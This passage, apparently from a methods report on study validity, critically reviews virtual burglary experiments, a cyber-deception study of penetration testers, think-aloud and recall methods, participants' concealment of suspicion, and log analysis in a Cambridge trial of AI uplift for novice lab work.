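| Value of items | £4,875 | £3,945 | £4,120 | £3,477 |
| Minutes spent | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.25 |

Every burglar went round to the back in both the real and the virtual house. The students didn't consider that passers-by could see the front door. However, the burglars chose both entrances in a single session, so some may have just repeated their first choice.

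The way they searched matched much less well. In the real house, the burglars' share of time in high-value areas was 38 percentage points above the students', but on the laptop it was only 7 points above. The difference kept its direction but shrank by about four-fifths, so it meets only half the standard for relative validity. Burglars also took fewer items than students in the real house but more on the laptop. Dividing the median value by the median number of items gives about £171 an item for burglars and £116 for students in the real house, compared with £106 and £102 on the laptop. By this rough measure, the burglars' advantage in choosing valuable items almost disappeared on the laptop.

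Nee and colleagues suspect that the basic graphics made it too obvious what to steal. In the real house, the students overlooked leather jackets in the hallway and didn't realise that some designer bags contained cash and phones. A sparse virtual room probably makes such things easier to spot, so beginners need less skill to do well.

Six people per group are too few to say exactly how much the contrast shrank. But the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that behaviour in the two houses was "almost identical", or Nee's claim, in a video on the University of Portsmouth's *The virtual burglary project* page, that people behave in exactly the same kind of way in both. The researchers compared burglars with students within each house, but reported no test of whether either group's behaviour differed between the two houses.

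The burglary in the real house was also staged. The burglars had permission to be there, nobody was going to come home, and they would leave with nothing. Neither version carried any risk of arrest. The experiment therefore tested the effect of replacing a physical house with a virtual one, much like comparing a driving simulator with a test track. It can't show how the risk of prison changes a burglar's behaviour.

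The burglars may have reacted to the staging. The researchers had made an upstairs recording room look like a music room. The burglars were suspicious of it and took only five items from it between them, while the students took 26. The researchers treat this as a sign of expertise, and it may be, but the burglars may also have been suspicious because few ordinary houses have such a room.

### A virtual street in prison

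Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning on the job*, ran a much larger test with 56 experienced burglars and 50 other offenders in British prisons. They also tested 55 non-offenders for comparison, recruited through job centres and community centres so that the groups would have similar backgrounds. Each man used a laptop to explore a terrace of five houses, choose one and burgle it. The researchers asked the men to act as they would in real life and to remember that someone might disturb them or the police might arrive.

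The researchers predicted that burglars would scout the street more efficiently, choose houses at the ends of the terrace, and enter at the rear. Inside, they expected burglars to concentrate on the floor one flight up, which held most of the valuables, and to be choosier about what they took. The table gives the main results; figures other than percentages are averages.

| | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
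|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before entering | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose an end house | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered at the rear | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of items | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |
| Presence (11 to 77) | 52.3 | 52.0 | 55.4 |
| Discomfort (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The choice of house is the most convincing result. Almost three-quarters of the burglars chose one of the two end houses, which are easier to get into and out of. People choosing at random among the five houses would pick an end house 40% of the time, and the other offenders and the non-offenders were close to that rate. Since the other offenders didn't share the burglars' preference, it probably comes from experience of burglary rather than from a criminal life in general.

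The evidence on rear entry is weaker. In 2015, all six burglars went to the back of the house and none of the six people in the comparison group did, but in this study only about half of the burglars did. The paper reports a p value of .04 for the difference between the groups, whereas a standard chi-square test on its counts gives about .07. Changes to the layout and the comparison group since 2015 may explain part of the drop, but such a complete difference among 12 people was likely to shrink in a larger sample anyway.

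Once inside, burglars spent significantly more time on the lucrative floor than on the ground floor, while the difference was not significant for other offenders or non-offenders. Nee and colleagues count this as support for their prediction that burglars would search more efficiently. But the groups didn't differ significantly from one another in the time they spent on any floor. Based on the paper's average times, burglars spent about 44% of their search on the lucrative floor, other offenders 45% and non-offenders 43%.

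Burglars did seem better at finding hidden valuables. Fourteen or fifteen of them found the ring, necklace and passport in a jewellery box inside a filing cabinet, compared with six to eight of the other offenders and six of the non-offenders.

Burglars still ended up with the least valuable haul, contrary to the researchers' expectations, though the difference was not significant. Non-offenders chose large televisions and computers. Carrying these slowed participants down, but they could leave items in the hallway and go back for more, and the software counted everything in the hallway as stolen once they left the house. One non-offender took 116 items, which he did not have to carry down the street unnoticed. Such hauls are an artifact of the simulator, and a researcher who measured skill by the value of the haul would have concluded that non-offenders were slightly better at burglary than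 burglars.

Presence is the feeling of being in the virtual place. The researchers regarded any score above 44 as high, and all three groups scored above that. The prisoners felt less comfortable than the non-offenders, which Nee and colleagues interpret as a sign that the simulation had recreated the context of the crime for them. But the other offenders, who had no burglaries to remember, were nearly as uncomfortable as the burglars. Perhaps prisoners just find it awkward to act out a crime in front of a researcher.

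The way the researchers identified experienced burglars may also have exaggerated the contrast, though it probably didn't create it, since all 56 men in the group said they had considerable experience. One criterion was how knowledgeably a man talked during the virtual burglary itself, so someone who claimed experience but sounded like a beginner was less likely to be included. The researchers could check offence records for only 20 of the 56, and 18 of those 20 had burglary convictions.

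### Residents, risks and accomplices

Later experiments changed features of the virtual street to see what deters burglars. In an early one, *Virtual burglary* (2017), van Gelder and colleagues had 77 male undergraduates burgle a virtual house while wearing a headset. Their heart rates rose as they did so, and students who faced a higher risk of getting caught stole fewer things and left sooner. People can evidently respond to an imaginary risk of arrest, but the experiment had no real burglary for comparison, so it couldn't show whether they responded as strongly as they would to a real one.

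*Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of a resident on actual burglars. In the study, 181 burglars in Dutch prisons and 172 university students scouted a virtual neighbourhood through a headset. Some saw nobody outside the houses except two distant passers-by. For the others, a man came out of his front door talking on the phone. He either ignored the participant, watched him, or watched him and then asked whether he needed help.

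The burglars who saw the resident rated the neighbourhood less attractive to burgle than those who did not (3.11 compared with 3.55 on a five-point scale) and thought they were more likely to get caught (3.32 compared with 2.82). Whether the resident ignored, watched or spoke to them made no significant difference.

The paper's title claims more than the results show. When the researchers asked burglars whether they would commit a burglary there and then, the average answer was 2.81 with a resident present and 2.77 without one. The resident also didn't significantly change how long they stayed or how far they walked. So he affected what burglars thought of the neighbourhood, but the experiment found no sign that he made them less willing to burgle it. The researchers also tested ten outcomes in each group, which makes it more likely that one or two would reach significance by chance.

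McClanahan (2025), in *How environmental features and perceptions influence the perceived risks and rewards*, reports a stronger design, with preregistered hypotheses. In that experiment, 160 imprisoned burglars explored a virtual neighbourhood where the houses differed in how risky and how rewarding they looked. As predicted, the burglars' perceptions changed with these features. More proficient burglars thought they were less likely to be seen or caught, and were therefore more likely to break in. This suggests that the most capable offenders are also the hardest to deter, which matters for anyone who wants to use beginners as substitutes.

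Burglars often work with a partner, but most of these simulations don't include one. Erber, Meenaghan and colleagues (2026), in *It’s better to be alone than in bad company*, had 67 pairs of students and 61 students on their own burgle the same virtual house. Pairs took longer and stole more in total, but less per person. Having a partner did not change how likely students thought they were to get caught. The researchers suggest that pairs may willingly take more risk even when it doesn't profit them. This seems doubtful, because staying longer in a virtual house isn't risky, and two students may have spent more time talking. The University of Portsmouth (2023) announced the experiment as the first stage of a project that would later test pairs of experienced burglars.

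### What students can stand in for

The resident experiment gives some support for using students to study general reactions to a cue. Students who saw the resident also thought the neighbourhood would be harder to burgle and its residents knew and looked out for each other. Van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues found no difference between burglars and students in how the different kinds of resident affected them. This doesn't prove that the effects were equal, but most people probably understand that a man standing in his front garden makes burglary riskier. A council that wanted to know whether visible residents make a street seem riskier could reasonably start with students.

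Students are less useful for estimating how strongly offenders hold a view. In the same experiment, burglars thought residents were more likely to intervene than students thought they were, whether or not the burglars had seen a resident. The burglars were also ten years older on average, and fewer of them came from the Netherlands, so the difference may not be due to experience of burglary. *Personality and burglary* also reports on 181 burglars and 172 students, who are probably the same people. If so, its comparisons have the same weakness.

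Students are most clearly poor substitutes for burglars when a task depends on practised skill. In *Examining students’ understanding of burglary behaviour*, Lunt and Talbot (2025) had undergraduates carry out a virtual burglary and compared them with experienced burglars from earlier research. The students' actions and their comments during the task showed a limited understanding of how burglars behave. Third-year students behaved no differently from first-years. The study was designed to find out whether students need advice on protecting their homes, but the result also suggests that asking educated people to imagine they are burglars doesn't give them a burglar's knowledge.

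Researchers may be too quick to call whatever burglars do expertise, though. In the 2019 prison study, burglars covered more ground than non-offenders in the same time, and Nee and colleagues described this as efficient scouting. In the Dutch study, burglars covered less ground than students, and van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues described that as efficient too. They point out that their neighbourhood was larger, which could explain the reversal. But if either result would have counted as evidence of expertise, neither is strong evidence for it. In a fairer test, researchers would predict beforehand whether burglars should cover more or less ground than non-offenders in a particular street.

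Comparing burglars with other burglars avoids some of these problems. *A comparison of younger and older burglars undertaking virtual burglaries* (Meenaghan, Nee and colleagues, 2023) studied 36 younger and 32 older convicted burglars. Both groups had criminal experience, so a difference between them couldn't come from comparing prisoners with undergraduates. It could still reflect age, since an older man may be more patient with a computer task or less used to a game controller.

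### Caught burglars and the missing risk

Nearly all the burglars in these experiments were in prison. If skill helps burglars avoid arrest, the experiments will underestimate what the best ones can do. Nee and colleagues reply that many of their burglars were in prison for other crimes, and that imprisoned and active burglars give very similar accounts in interviews of how they choose houses. They also cite figures showing that police solve only about 17% of burglaries in England and Wales. This low rate supports their case less than it might seem to, because a man who commits hundreds of burglaries will probably be caught eventually, while one who commits a few very careful ones may not be. The prison sample therefore over-represents prolific offenders.

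Prisoners also have reasons to put on a performance. A burglar might want to impress the researcher with his skill, keep his best methods to himself, or seem reformed. Nee and colleagues told volunteers that they needed people both with and without experience of burglary, which removed one reason to lie about it, and they anonymised the data. But a man who knows that researchers are studying how burglars think can still act the way burglars are supposed to act. One prisoner said that a burglar first goes upstairs and looks for gold. He may well do that himself, but he was also describing what burglars are supposed to do. The students in the 2015 experiment had to rely on television and guesswork to play a burglar.

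The lack of fear and reward is harder to fix. Van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues accept that the risks of a real burglary are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to reproduce. A prisoner can linger in a virtual bedroom without risking arrest, and he won't get any money for the jewellery. Raising the simulated stakes may barely affect his caution, as when Holt and Laury raised the imaginary prizes in their lotteries. Burglars might react to a resident in the right way but too weakly, or fail to distinguish a mild risk from a serious one. That could be why a resident who spoke to them had no more effect than one who ignored them, although the difference may also be small in real life.

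Neither the 2019 study nor the Dutch one compared burglars' choices in the virtual street with the burglaries they had actually committed. Police files often record how an intruder got in and what he took, so researchers could use them to check whether men who entered by the back door in the laptop simulation had also done so in their known offences. The files would cover only a fraction of a prolific burglar's offences, perhaps the more careless ones, but they would still provide a better test than another comparison with students.

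The outside evidence so far is about burglars in general. Nee and colleagues cite studies of burgled and unburgled homes that broadly agree with what burglars say about attractive targets. Burglars in the virtual house also took 8 or 9 minutes on average, within the 8 to 12 minutes that security websites give for real burglaries. This makes the simulation more credible as a model of the average burglary, but a participant could match the average and still behave quite differently from how he does in real burglaries. In *Virtual Reality for Criminologists*, Van Gelder presents the technology as an ecologically valid alternative to conventional methods, meaning its results should carry over to real settings. It is probably better than asking people about photographs, but whether people behave the same way in virtual and real burglaries remains largely untested.

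### Warning professional hackers about deception

Researchers can study computer intrusion without recruiting criminals, because companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa study, in which 123 of these professionals spent a day attacking a simulated network. For about half of them, the network contained decoys, which are fake computers meant to waste an attacker's time and set off alarms. The researchers also told about half of the testers, including some with decoys and some without, that there might be deception on the network. They assigned people to the four groups at random, which let them isolate the effect of the warning. Burglary researchers can't assign criminal experience at random, so they can't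 isolate its effect in the same way.

Among testers whose network had decoys, those who received the warning set off their first decoy alarm after an average of 11.7 minutes, compared with 20.6 minutes for those who did not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that many went looking for the deception, and one tester admitted to probably having wasted a lot of time on this. Later in the day, however, only 11 of the warned testers tried to log on to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others. The researchers attribute this to slower progress, but greater wariness would produce much the same result.

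The warning also changed how testers explained what happened. Those who weren't warned tended to blame their tools or themselves when an attack on a decoy failed. The one tester who correctly identified some decoys also mistook several real computers for decoys, and said that every machine had started to look suspicious. On the network without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect on performance, but some people still blamed deception that didn't exist. One reported that the network was full of deception, which had taken up most of their day.

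All the testers knew they were in an exercise, so the study doesn't measure the effect of knowing that a task is simulated. It shows that a short, vague sentence in the instructions can change what experienced professionals look for. The wording may matter a good deal, since participants in an earlier pilot study slowed down at first when researchers told them specifically to expect decoys.

It is less clear whether criminals would react the same way. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that testers are a different population from malicious hackers, and that some may have felt little need for caution because nothing real was at stake. A tester who suspects decoys can hunt for them out of curiosity because setting off an alarm has no consequences for him, but a criminal who touched one might lose access to the network or be arrested.

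## What people say they were thinking: think-aloud, recall and interviews

Researchers can record every machine that a penetration tester attacks, but they learned that one tester had begun to find every machine suspicious only because the tester said so. Psychologists call such statements verbal reports. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work (a concurrent report) or describe it afterwards (a retrospective report).

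Verbal reports are probably the most direct evidence of response processes, the thoughts and actions behind a score. But talking may change how people do the task, and what they say may be incomplete or untrue.

### What people can report without changing the task

Think-aloud researchers still rely on a model from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). It assumes that people can report what they are attending to, and that they hold this information in short-term memory, which has room for perhaps four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report "315", the result of 7 × 45, because she has to hold on to it, but she can't say how she knew that 3 + 4 is 7, because she retrieves that answer from long-term memory in one step.

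If a participant's thought is already in words, saying it aloud should neither slow her down nor change what she does next. If it is an image or a movement, she has to find words for it, so she may work more slowly and leave things out of what she says, but she should still solve the problem in the same way. If researchers ask for her reasons, she may have to think about something she would otherwise have ignored, which can change how she does the task.

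The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly fit these predictions. In a 1973 experiment, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of a letter, such as its size or colour, marked it as correct. They solved as many problems as 20 people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In a 1962 experiment, people moved a stack of disks between pegs in a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. Those who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards. A later experiment found that thinking of reasons silently helped just as much, so the benefit seems to come from the reasoning rather than the speaking.

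A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best supports the same distinction. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that it covered 94 studies and found that only voicing thoughts did not alter performance, while having to explain them improved it. The meta-analysis is not independent of the theory, since Ericsson helped write both. An average of no effect can also hide effects on particular tasks. A collection of abstracts, *Sample records for thinking aloud affect*, includes two exceptions. Fox and Charness (2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. In a study of software testing, people's estimates of time while thinking aloud were not comparable with those they made in silence.

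The wording of instructions matters because asking a volunteer in an uplift study why she believes the AI system's answer may lead her to check it for the first time. Her work may then be better than it would have been without the question.

### From an assumption to a coded transcript

A hospital might time how quickly nurses respond when a manikin's oxygen level falls, and treat a fast response as a sign that they would notice a real patient getting worse. Researchers who want to check this should first write down the assumed process, in which the nurse notices the alarm, takes it as information about the patient, considers what could be wrong, and acts to help. They should also list other processes that would produce the same response time, such as waiting for an alarm because simulations always have one.

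When researchers collect think-aloud reports, they need to have participants practise beforehand and prompt them when they fall silent, according to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols*. The prompt should be as neutral as "keep talking", because "why did you do that?" is a request for an explanation.

Here is part of an invented transcript, with the code that a researcher might give each remark.

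| Time | What the nurse says | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | "He looks comfortable. Pulse is 84." | Assesses the patient |
| 0:45 | "Nothing's gone wrong yet, so something's about to." | Expects an event |
| 1:10 | "There's the alarm. That must be the test." | Treats the alarm as part of the test |
| 1:14 | "Oxygen's 86%. I'll sit him up and give him some." | Interprets the sign and treats the patient |
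| 1:30 | "I'd better say out loud that I'm calling the doctor." | Acts for the assessor |

She responded four seconds after the alarm, which would earn full marks. Her treatment fits the hospital's assumptions, but her speed may not, because she was already waiting for something to go wrong. On a ward, she would have had no particular reason to expect an alarm then and might have finished another job first.

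The researchers define each code in a codebook, with examples. The coders shouldn't know anyone's score, because a coder who knew that a nurse had full marks might dismiss her remark "that must be the test" as a joke. This blinding is rarely complete, though, because coders can often tell from a transcript how well someone did.

At least two people should code some of the same remarks separately. The percentage on which they agree can look impressive when a code is rare. Say two coders each mark 10 of 100 remarks as thoughts about the test, but only five of their choices are the same. They agree on those five and on 85 others, or 90% in total. If they had each marked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, since (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82. A common correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

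(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The researchers look at the scores only after this. If nurses who were waiting for an alarm responded in 5 seconds on average and the others in 12, the hospital may partly be measuring familiarity with simulations. But good nurses may also be more alert. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could sound an alarm after the exercise seems to be over, much as Landman and colleagues did with their unexpected stall.

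### What coded reports have found

A situational judgement test describes a scene and asks people to choose or rank possible responses. Wolcott, Lobczowski and colleagues (2020), in *Situational judgment test validity*, studied how 15 pharmacy students and 15 practising pharmacists answered a 12-item test of empathy. Participants thought aloud as they ranked the responses, and the interviewer said only "keep talking" after five seconds of silence. Each person then had a cognitive interview, in which the interviewer asks how someone understood a question and chose an answer.

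People often changed the scenarios in their heads. In one item, someone asks to go ahead of you in a queue, and the text says agreeing will definitely make you late for a presentation. One participant assumed it probably wouldn't. The ranking alone would not have shown that this person was responding to a different scenario.

The participants were also supposed to imagine that the test would decide who got into a health programme, but most said they had forgotten this. That may explain why they rarely mentioned tailoring their answers to an assessor. So the study can't show how real applicants think when a place depends on the result.

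Two coders agreed on 80.2% of the first batch of interview transcripts and 97.7% of the second. But for the second batch, one researcher coded the transcripts and the other checked the codes, and accepting someone's code is easier than choosing the same one independently. The lead researcher then coded the rest alone. Agreement on the think-aloud transcripts rose in the same way, from 87.5% to 94.9%.

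Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students write down the reasons for their answers. Each question gave a short case followed by a new fact. For example, students read about a man with chest pain and shortness of breath, then judged whether a swollen leg made a blood clot in the lung more or less likely. They earned full credit for matching the most common answer from a panel of experts, and partial credit for matching a less common one.

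The students' reasoning was sound for 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit (99.6%) and for 696 of the 700 that earned partial credit (99.4%). Of the 315 answers that earned no credit, 312 came from faulty reasoning (99.0%).

I would not put much weight on these figures.

Wan alone coded the reasons, using categories that combined the quality of the reasoning with the credit earned, so the coding was evidently not blind. Students also had to write their reasons before choosing an answer, and explaining in this way can change the choice. The paper reports that a significant number of students got no credit on a question about stomach pain because they assumed that the pain had persisted or come back. It classes their reasoning as correct but matching no expert's answer, yet it counts only three such cases in the whole study. The reasons still helped the researchers find and rewrite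 an ambiguous question.

Interviews can also reveal strategies aimed at the scoring. Yeh, Mukhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Response Process Validity Evidence for Video Commentary Assessment in Surgery*, interviewed 48 surgical residents about a test of how well they could picture an operation. Some focused on speed or collecting points, while others tried to be logical or relevant. On a six-point agreement scale, they gave an average rating of 5.0 to the statement that scores reflected how quickly they could speak, and 4.4 to the statement that scores reflected their knowledge of anatomy. The residents understood the test's purpose fairly well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their different strategies.

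### Talking, remembering and looking

Each method interferes with the task in its own way and leaves out different things.

| Method | What it can disturb | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent think-aloud | Attention, speed and conversation with colleagues | Automatic steps and thoughts at the busiest moments |
| Recall prompted by video | Little during the task, apart from the presence of a camera | Thoughts that people have forgotten |
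| Cognitive interview | Later tasks, if the questions give people ideas | Anything that the interviewer doesn't ask about |
| Eye tracking | Comfort and movement, if people have to wear the equipment | What people thought about the things they looked at |

Ericsson and Simon point out that people under a heavy mental load tend to stop talking, so a pilot with a failing engine may go quiet at the moment that interests researchers most. If he keeps talking, he may have less attention for flying. In a real medical emergency, the patient would also hear every doubt the doctor voiced. For dangerous or fast tasks, it is usually better to ask people afterwards what they were thinking.

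Doctors may also censor themselves when they think aloud. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, warns that they may want to give acceptable answers when a researcher is listening. Doctors who recall their thoughts afterwards may do the same, but by then the wish to sound sensible can't affect the treatment.

Researchers need to ask people what they were thinking soon afterwards, because people can lose a thought from short-term memory within seconds of turning to something else, and they store only part of it for later. Video helps people find the right moment, as it did for the Australian students who treated the injured cyclist. Burglars could similarly watch a replay of their route through a virtual house. But a nurse who sees herself reach for the phone in a video may infer why she did it and sincerely report this as a memory.

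*Talk it out* (2025), a small comparison from Maastricht University, supports having people talk during the task, at least for verbal problems. Five biomedical students thought aloud while taking a selection test, and five others described their thinking afterwards. Those who talked during the test explained their reasoning more clearly and in more depth, and said that it felt easier and more natural. That doesn't necessarily mean their accounts were more accurate. They also got higher scores, though with five people in each group, that could easily be chance. If thinking aloud did improve their performance, that would be a reason not to compare their scores with those of people who didn't do it.

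Eye tracking doesn't require participants to talk or remember, but the same gaze pattern can have different explanations. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* gives the example of a series of glances at a text, which could mean that the reader is summarising or comparing. A nurse who keeps looking at a silent monitor might be worried about her patient or waiting for the scenario to begin. After establishing where she looked with the eye tracker, researchers could show her the recording and ask about those glances. Her recall could suggest why she looked there.

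For a long uplift study, ten minutes of recall at the end of some sessions seems more practical than thinking aloud, which nobody can keep up through eight weeks of laboratory work. Volunteers can use their own notes or screen recordings to jog their memory.

### Reporting a thought and explaining a choice

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known attack on verbal reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

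They also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to make one cord swing like a pendulum. When people were stuck, the experimenter casually set a cord in motion, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said this hint had helped. Everyone who had first seen a different, useless hint credited that one.

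Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories of cause and effect, and are right only when those theories happen to fit. They admit they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence does not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, which are cues to what the researchers expect.

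The more useful reply to the sceptics is that their questions were about causes. Ericsson and Simon argue that people give inaccurate reports when researchers ask for information they never attended to and so must infer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper could truthfully say, "I looked at the last pair and thought they felt finer," without knowing that the pair's position had made it seem finer.

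People sometimes know a lot about what influenced them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reported studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, which varied on nine features, and then said how much each feature had mattered. The researchers also estimated each feature's weight from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for films. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, so they weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had chosen. But about half the people in the studies of homes used only one feature, which is easy to report. A burglar choosing a house or a pilot reacting to a stall may know much less about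 what influenced them.

A nurse's statement "I thought the alarm must be the test" is better evidence than "I responded faster because it was a test". She may well remember what she thought, but she hasn't seen how quickly she would have responded to the same alarm on a ward. To test the second claim, researchers would have to vary what nurses expect and measure how quickly they respond.

### Reasons to keep quiet

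People who see through a test and play along may not admit it afterwards. Taylor and Shepperd's *Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* describes an accident in their laboratory in the 1990s. Seven students were receiving false feedback on a task. When the experimenter left the room, they compared results, against his instructions, and realised that the feedback was false. A graduate student posing as an eighth participant saw it happen. The experimenter later announced that the study had involved deception and asked three times whether anyone had been suspicious. Nobody admitted it, and six of the seven had already filled in a questionnaire as if they believed the feedback.

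Taylor and Shepperd suggest that the students didn't want to admit breaking a rule, spoil the experiment or look foolish if they were wrong. Their case is unusual because all seven had broken a rule together, but participants in a 1998 experiment by Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini were similarly unforthcoming. Only one of 81 admitted that someone had given them the answer beforehand.

An examinee has similar reasons to hide a strategy. A nurse may not want to tell her employer that she recited her checks to earn marks, and a volunteer in an uplift study who pasted in the model's answers may worry about her bonus. An interviewer from outside the team can promise examinees that nothing they say will affect their results. A written questionnaire may also help. In Newberry's 1973 experiments, 30% to 80% of participants lied about having received information, and they were more likely to admit it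 on paper than to an experimenter.

Asking people directly whether they were suspicious could also lead some to decide afterwards that they had been, even if they hadn't. A preprint, *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, found no support for this, but starting with questions that don't suggest an answer is still sensible.

### What to ask and when

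For the nurse with the manikin, an interviewer might ask these questions in order:

1. Tell me everything you remember thinking from just before the alarm until you called the doctor.
2. What were you expecting to happen next?
3. When the alarm sounded, what did you take it to mean?
4. What did you think the assessors were looking for?
5. Did you do anything, or leave anything out, because you knew nobody could be hurt?

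The order matters because each question reveals more of what the interviewer is looking for. If she mentions the test in answer to the first question, the interviewer hasn't suggested it. A "yes" to the last question is weaker evidence, partly because the question asks about a cause, but she may be able to name a step she skipped, which researchers can check against the video. An answer to "What would you have done on the ward?" is weaker still, because she has to imagine it.

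The interviewer should ask the questions straight after the scenario, before the participant learns her score or talks to colleagues. The last two questions should wait until she has finished all her scenarios, because they could lead her to think about the scoring or the lack of danger in later ones.

Researchers running an uplift study can ask much the same questions about one event in a session. If a volunteer's cell culture died, for example, they can ask what she thought of doing next, whether she repeated the step partly because the materials were free, and whether she put anything in her written plan mainly because she thought the markers would want it. Researchers should interview both groups on the same schedule, and could wait until the end of the trial to interview a random part of each group. If the volunteers interviewed during the trial do better than the others, the questions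 have probably changed how they work.

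## What logs, recordings and observers show in AI uplift trials

A volunteer may tell an interviewer that she repeated a failed step twice when she repeated it five times. Researchers can check her account against process data, the time-stamped records of what she did. These records don't depend on her memory or candor, but researchers still have to interpret them.

| Record | What it captures | What it leaves unclear |
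|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | What she asked the AI system and what it answered | Whether she read, believed or followed the answer |
| Searches and page visits | Where else she looked, and for how long | Whether she was reading a page or had just left it open |
| Keystrokes | Typing, pasting, deleting and pausing | Why she paused |
| Screen video | Everything she did on the computer, in order | What she did at the bench |
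| Requests for materials | What she planned to use, and when | Whether she understood the choice or copied a list |
| Observers' notes | How she handled equipment and where she got stuck | Anything the observer missed or misread |

### From a log entry to evidence

To claim that volunteers check an AI system's advice before acting on it, researchers first need to define an event that two people searching the logs would count the same way. They might count a check whenever a volunteer reads a reply recommending a material, then opens another source that mentions the material before requesting it. They then need to explain why this event would indicate checking and what else could cause it, such as a volunteer opening the page only to see what the bottle looks like.

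Researchers then compare the log with another source, such as screen video or the participant's notebook, for a sample of cases. The sample should include cases where the log shows no check, because the rule will miss some checks, such as a follow-up question to the same model. Suppose the log shows checks before 100 of 400 requests. In the sample, the video confirms 80% of the logged checks but also shows checks before 20% of the requests where the log had none. The best estimate is then (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 300) = 140 requests, or 35% instead of 25%. If the rule misses more checks in one group than in the other, the raw counts could also show a false difference between the groups.

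In the Cambridge laboratory trial, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials on the DNA task sooner than the control group. Hong and colleagues also compared the requests with what the task needed and found that the two groups had asked for the correct materials at similar rates, so the earlier requests did not necessarily mean faster progress.

### Eight weeks in the Cambridge laboratory

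Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit Active Site, randomly gave 77 of 153 beginners access to AI and left the other 76 with only the internet. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and all had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group, and nobody in either group could post questions or send messages.

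The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The table shows how many people in each group succeeded.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
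| Joining pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is the main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

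After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that uses results on one task to inform the estimate for another. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and compared how many people in each group completed each step. The share was larger in the AI group for 21 of the steps. These aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four.

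The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (p = .025). Excluding people for poor attendance can bias a comparison, just as excluding them for low effort can, but the difference among all participants was almost significant (p = .059). Mid-2025 models probably helped beginners somewhat, mainly in getting started and keeping cells alive. The trial can't show whether they helped anyone finish the whole sequence.

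### What the Cambridge records explain

The chat logs make it unlikely that the benefit was small because the AI group as a whole ignored its models. Its members sent an average of 23 prompts a day, spent more time with the models than on any single website, and searched the internet less than the control group did. But individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words used to measure text).

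It is harder to tell whether people used the models badly. According to the paper, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sickly cells might have got them better advice. That figure is probably too high, because the records from Anthropic's Claude didn't include files, so the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the group's use, and anyone who uploaded images only to Claude was counted as never having uploaded one. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the lack of uploads as an example of how participants may be slow to learn to use AI, so that a trial understates what a model can do in practice.

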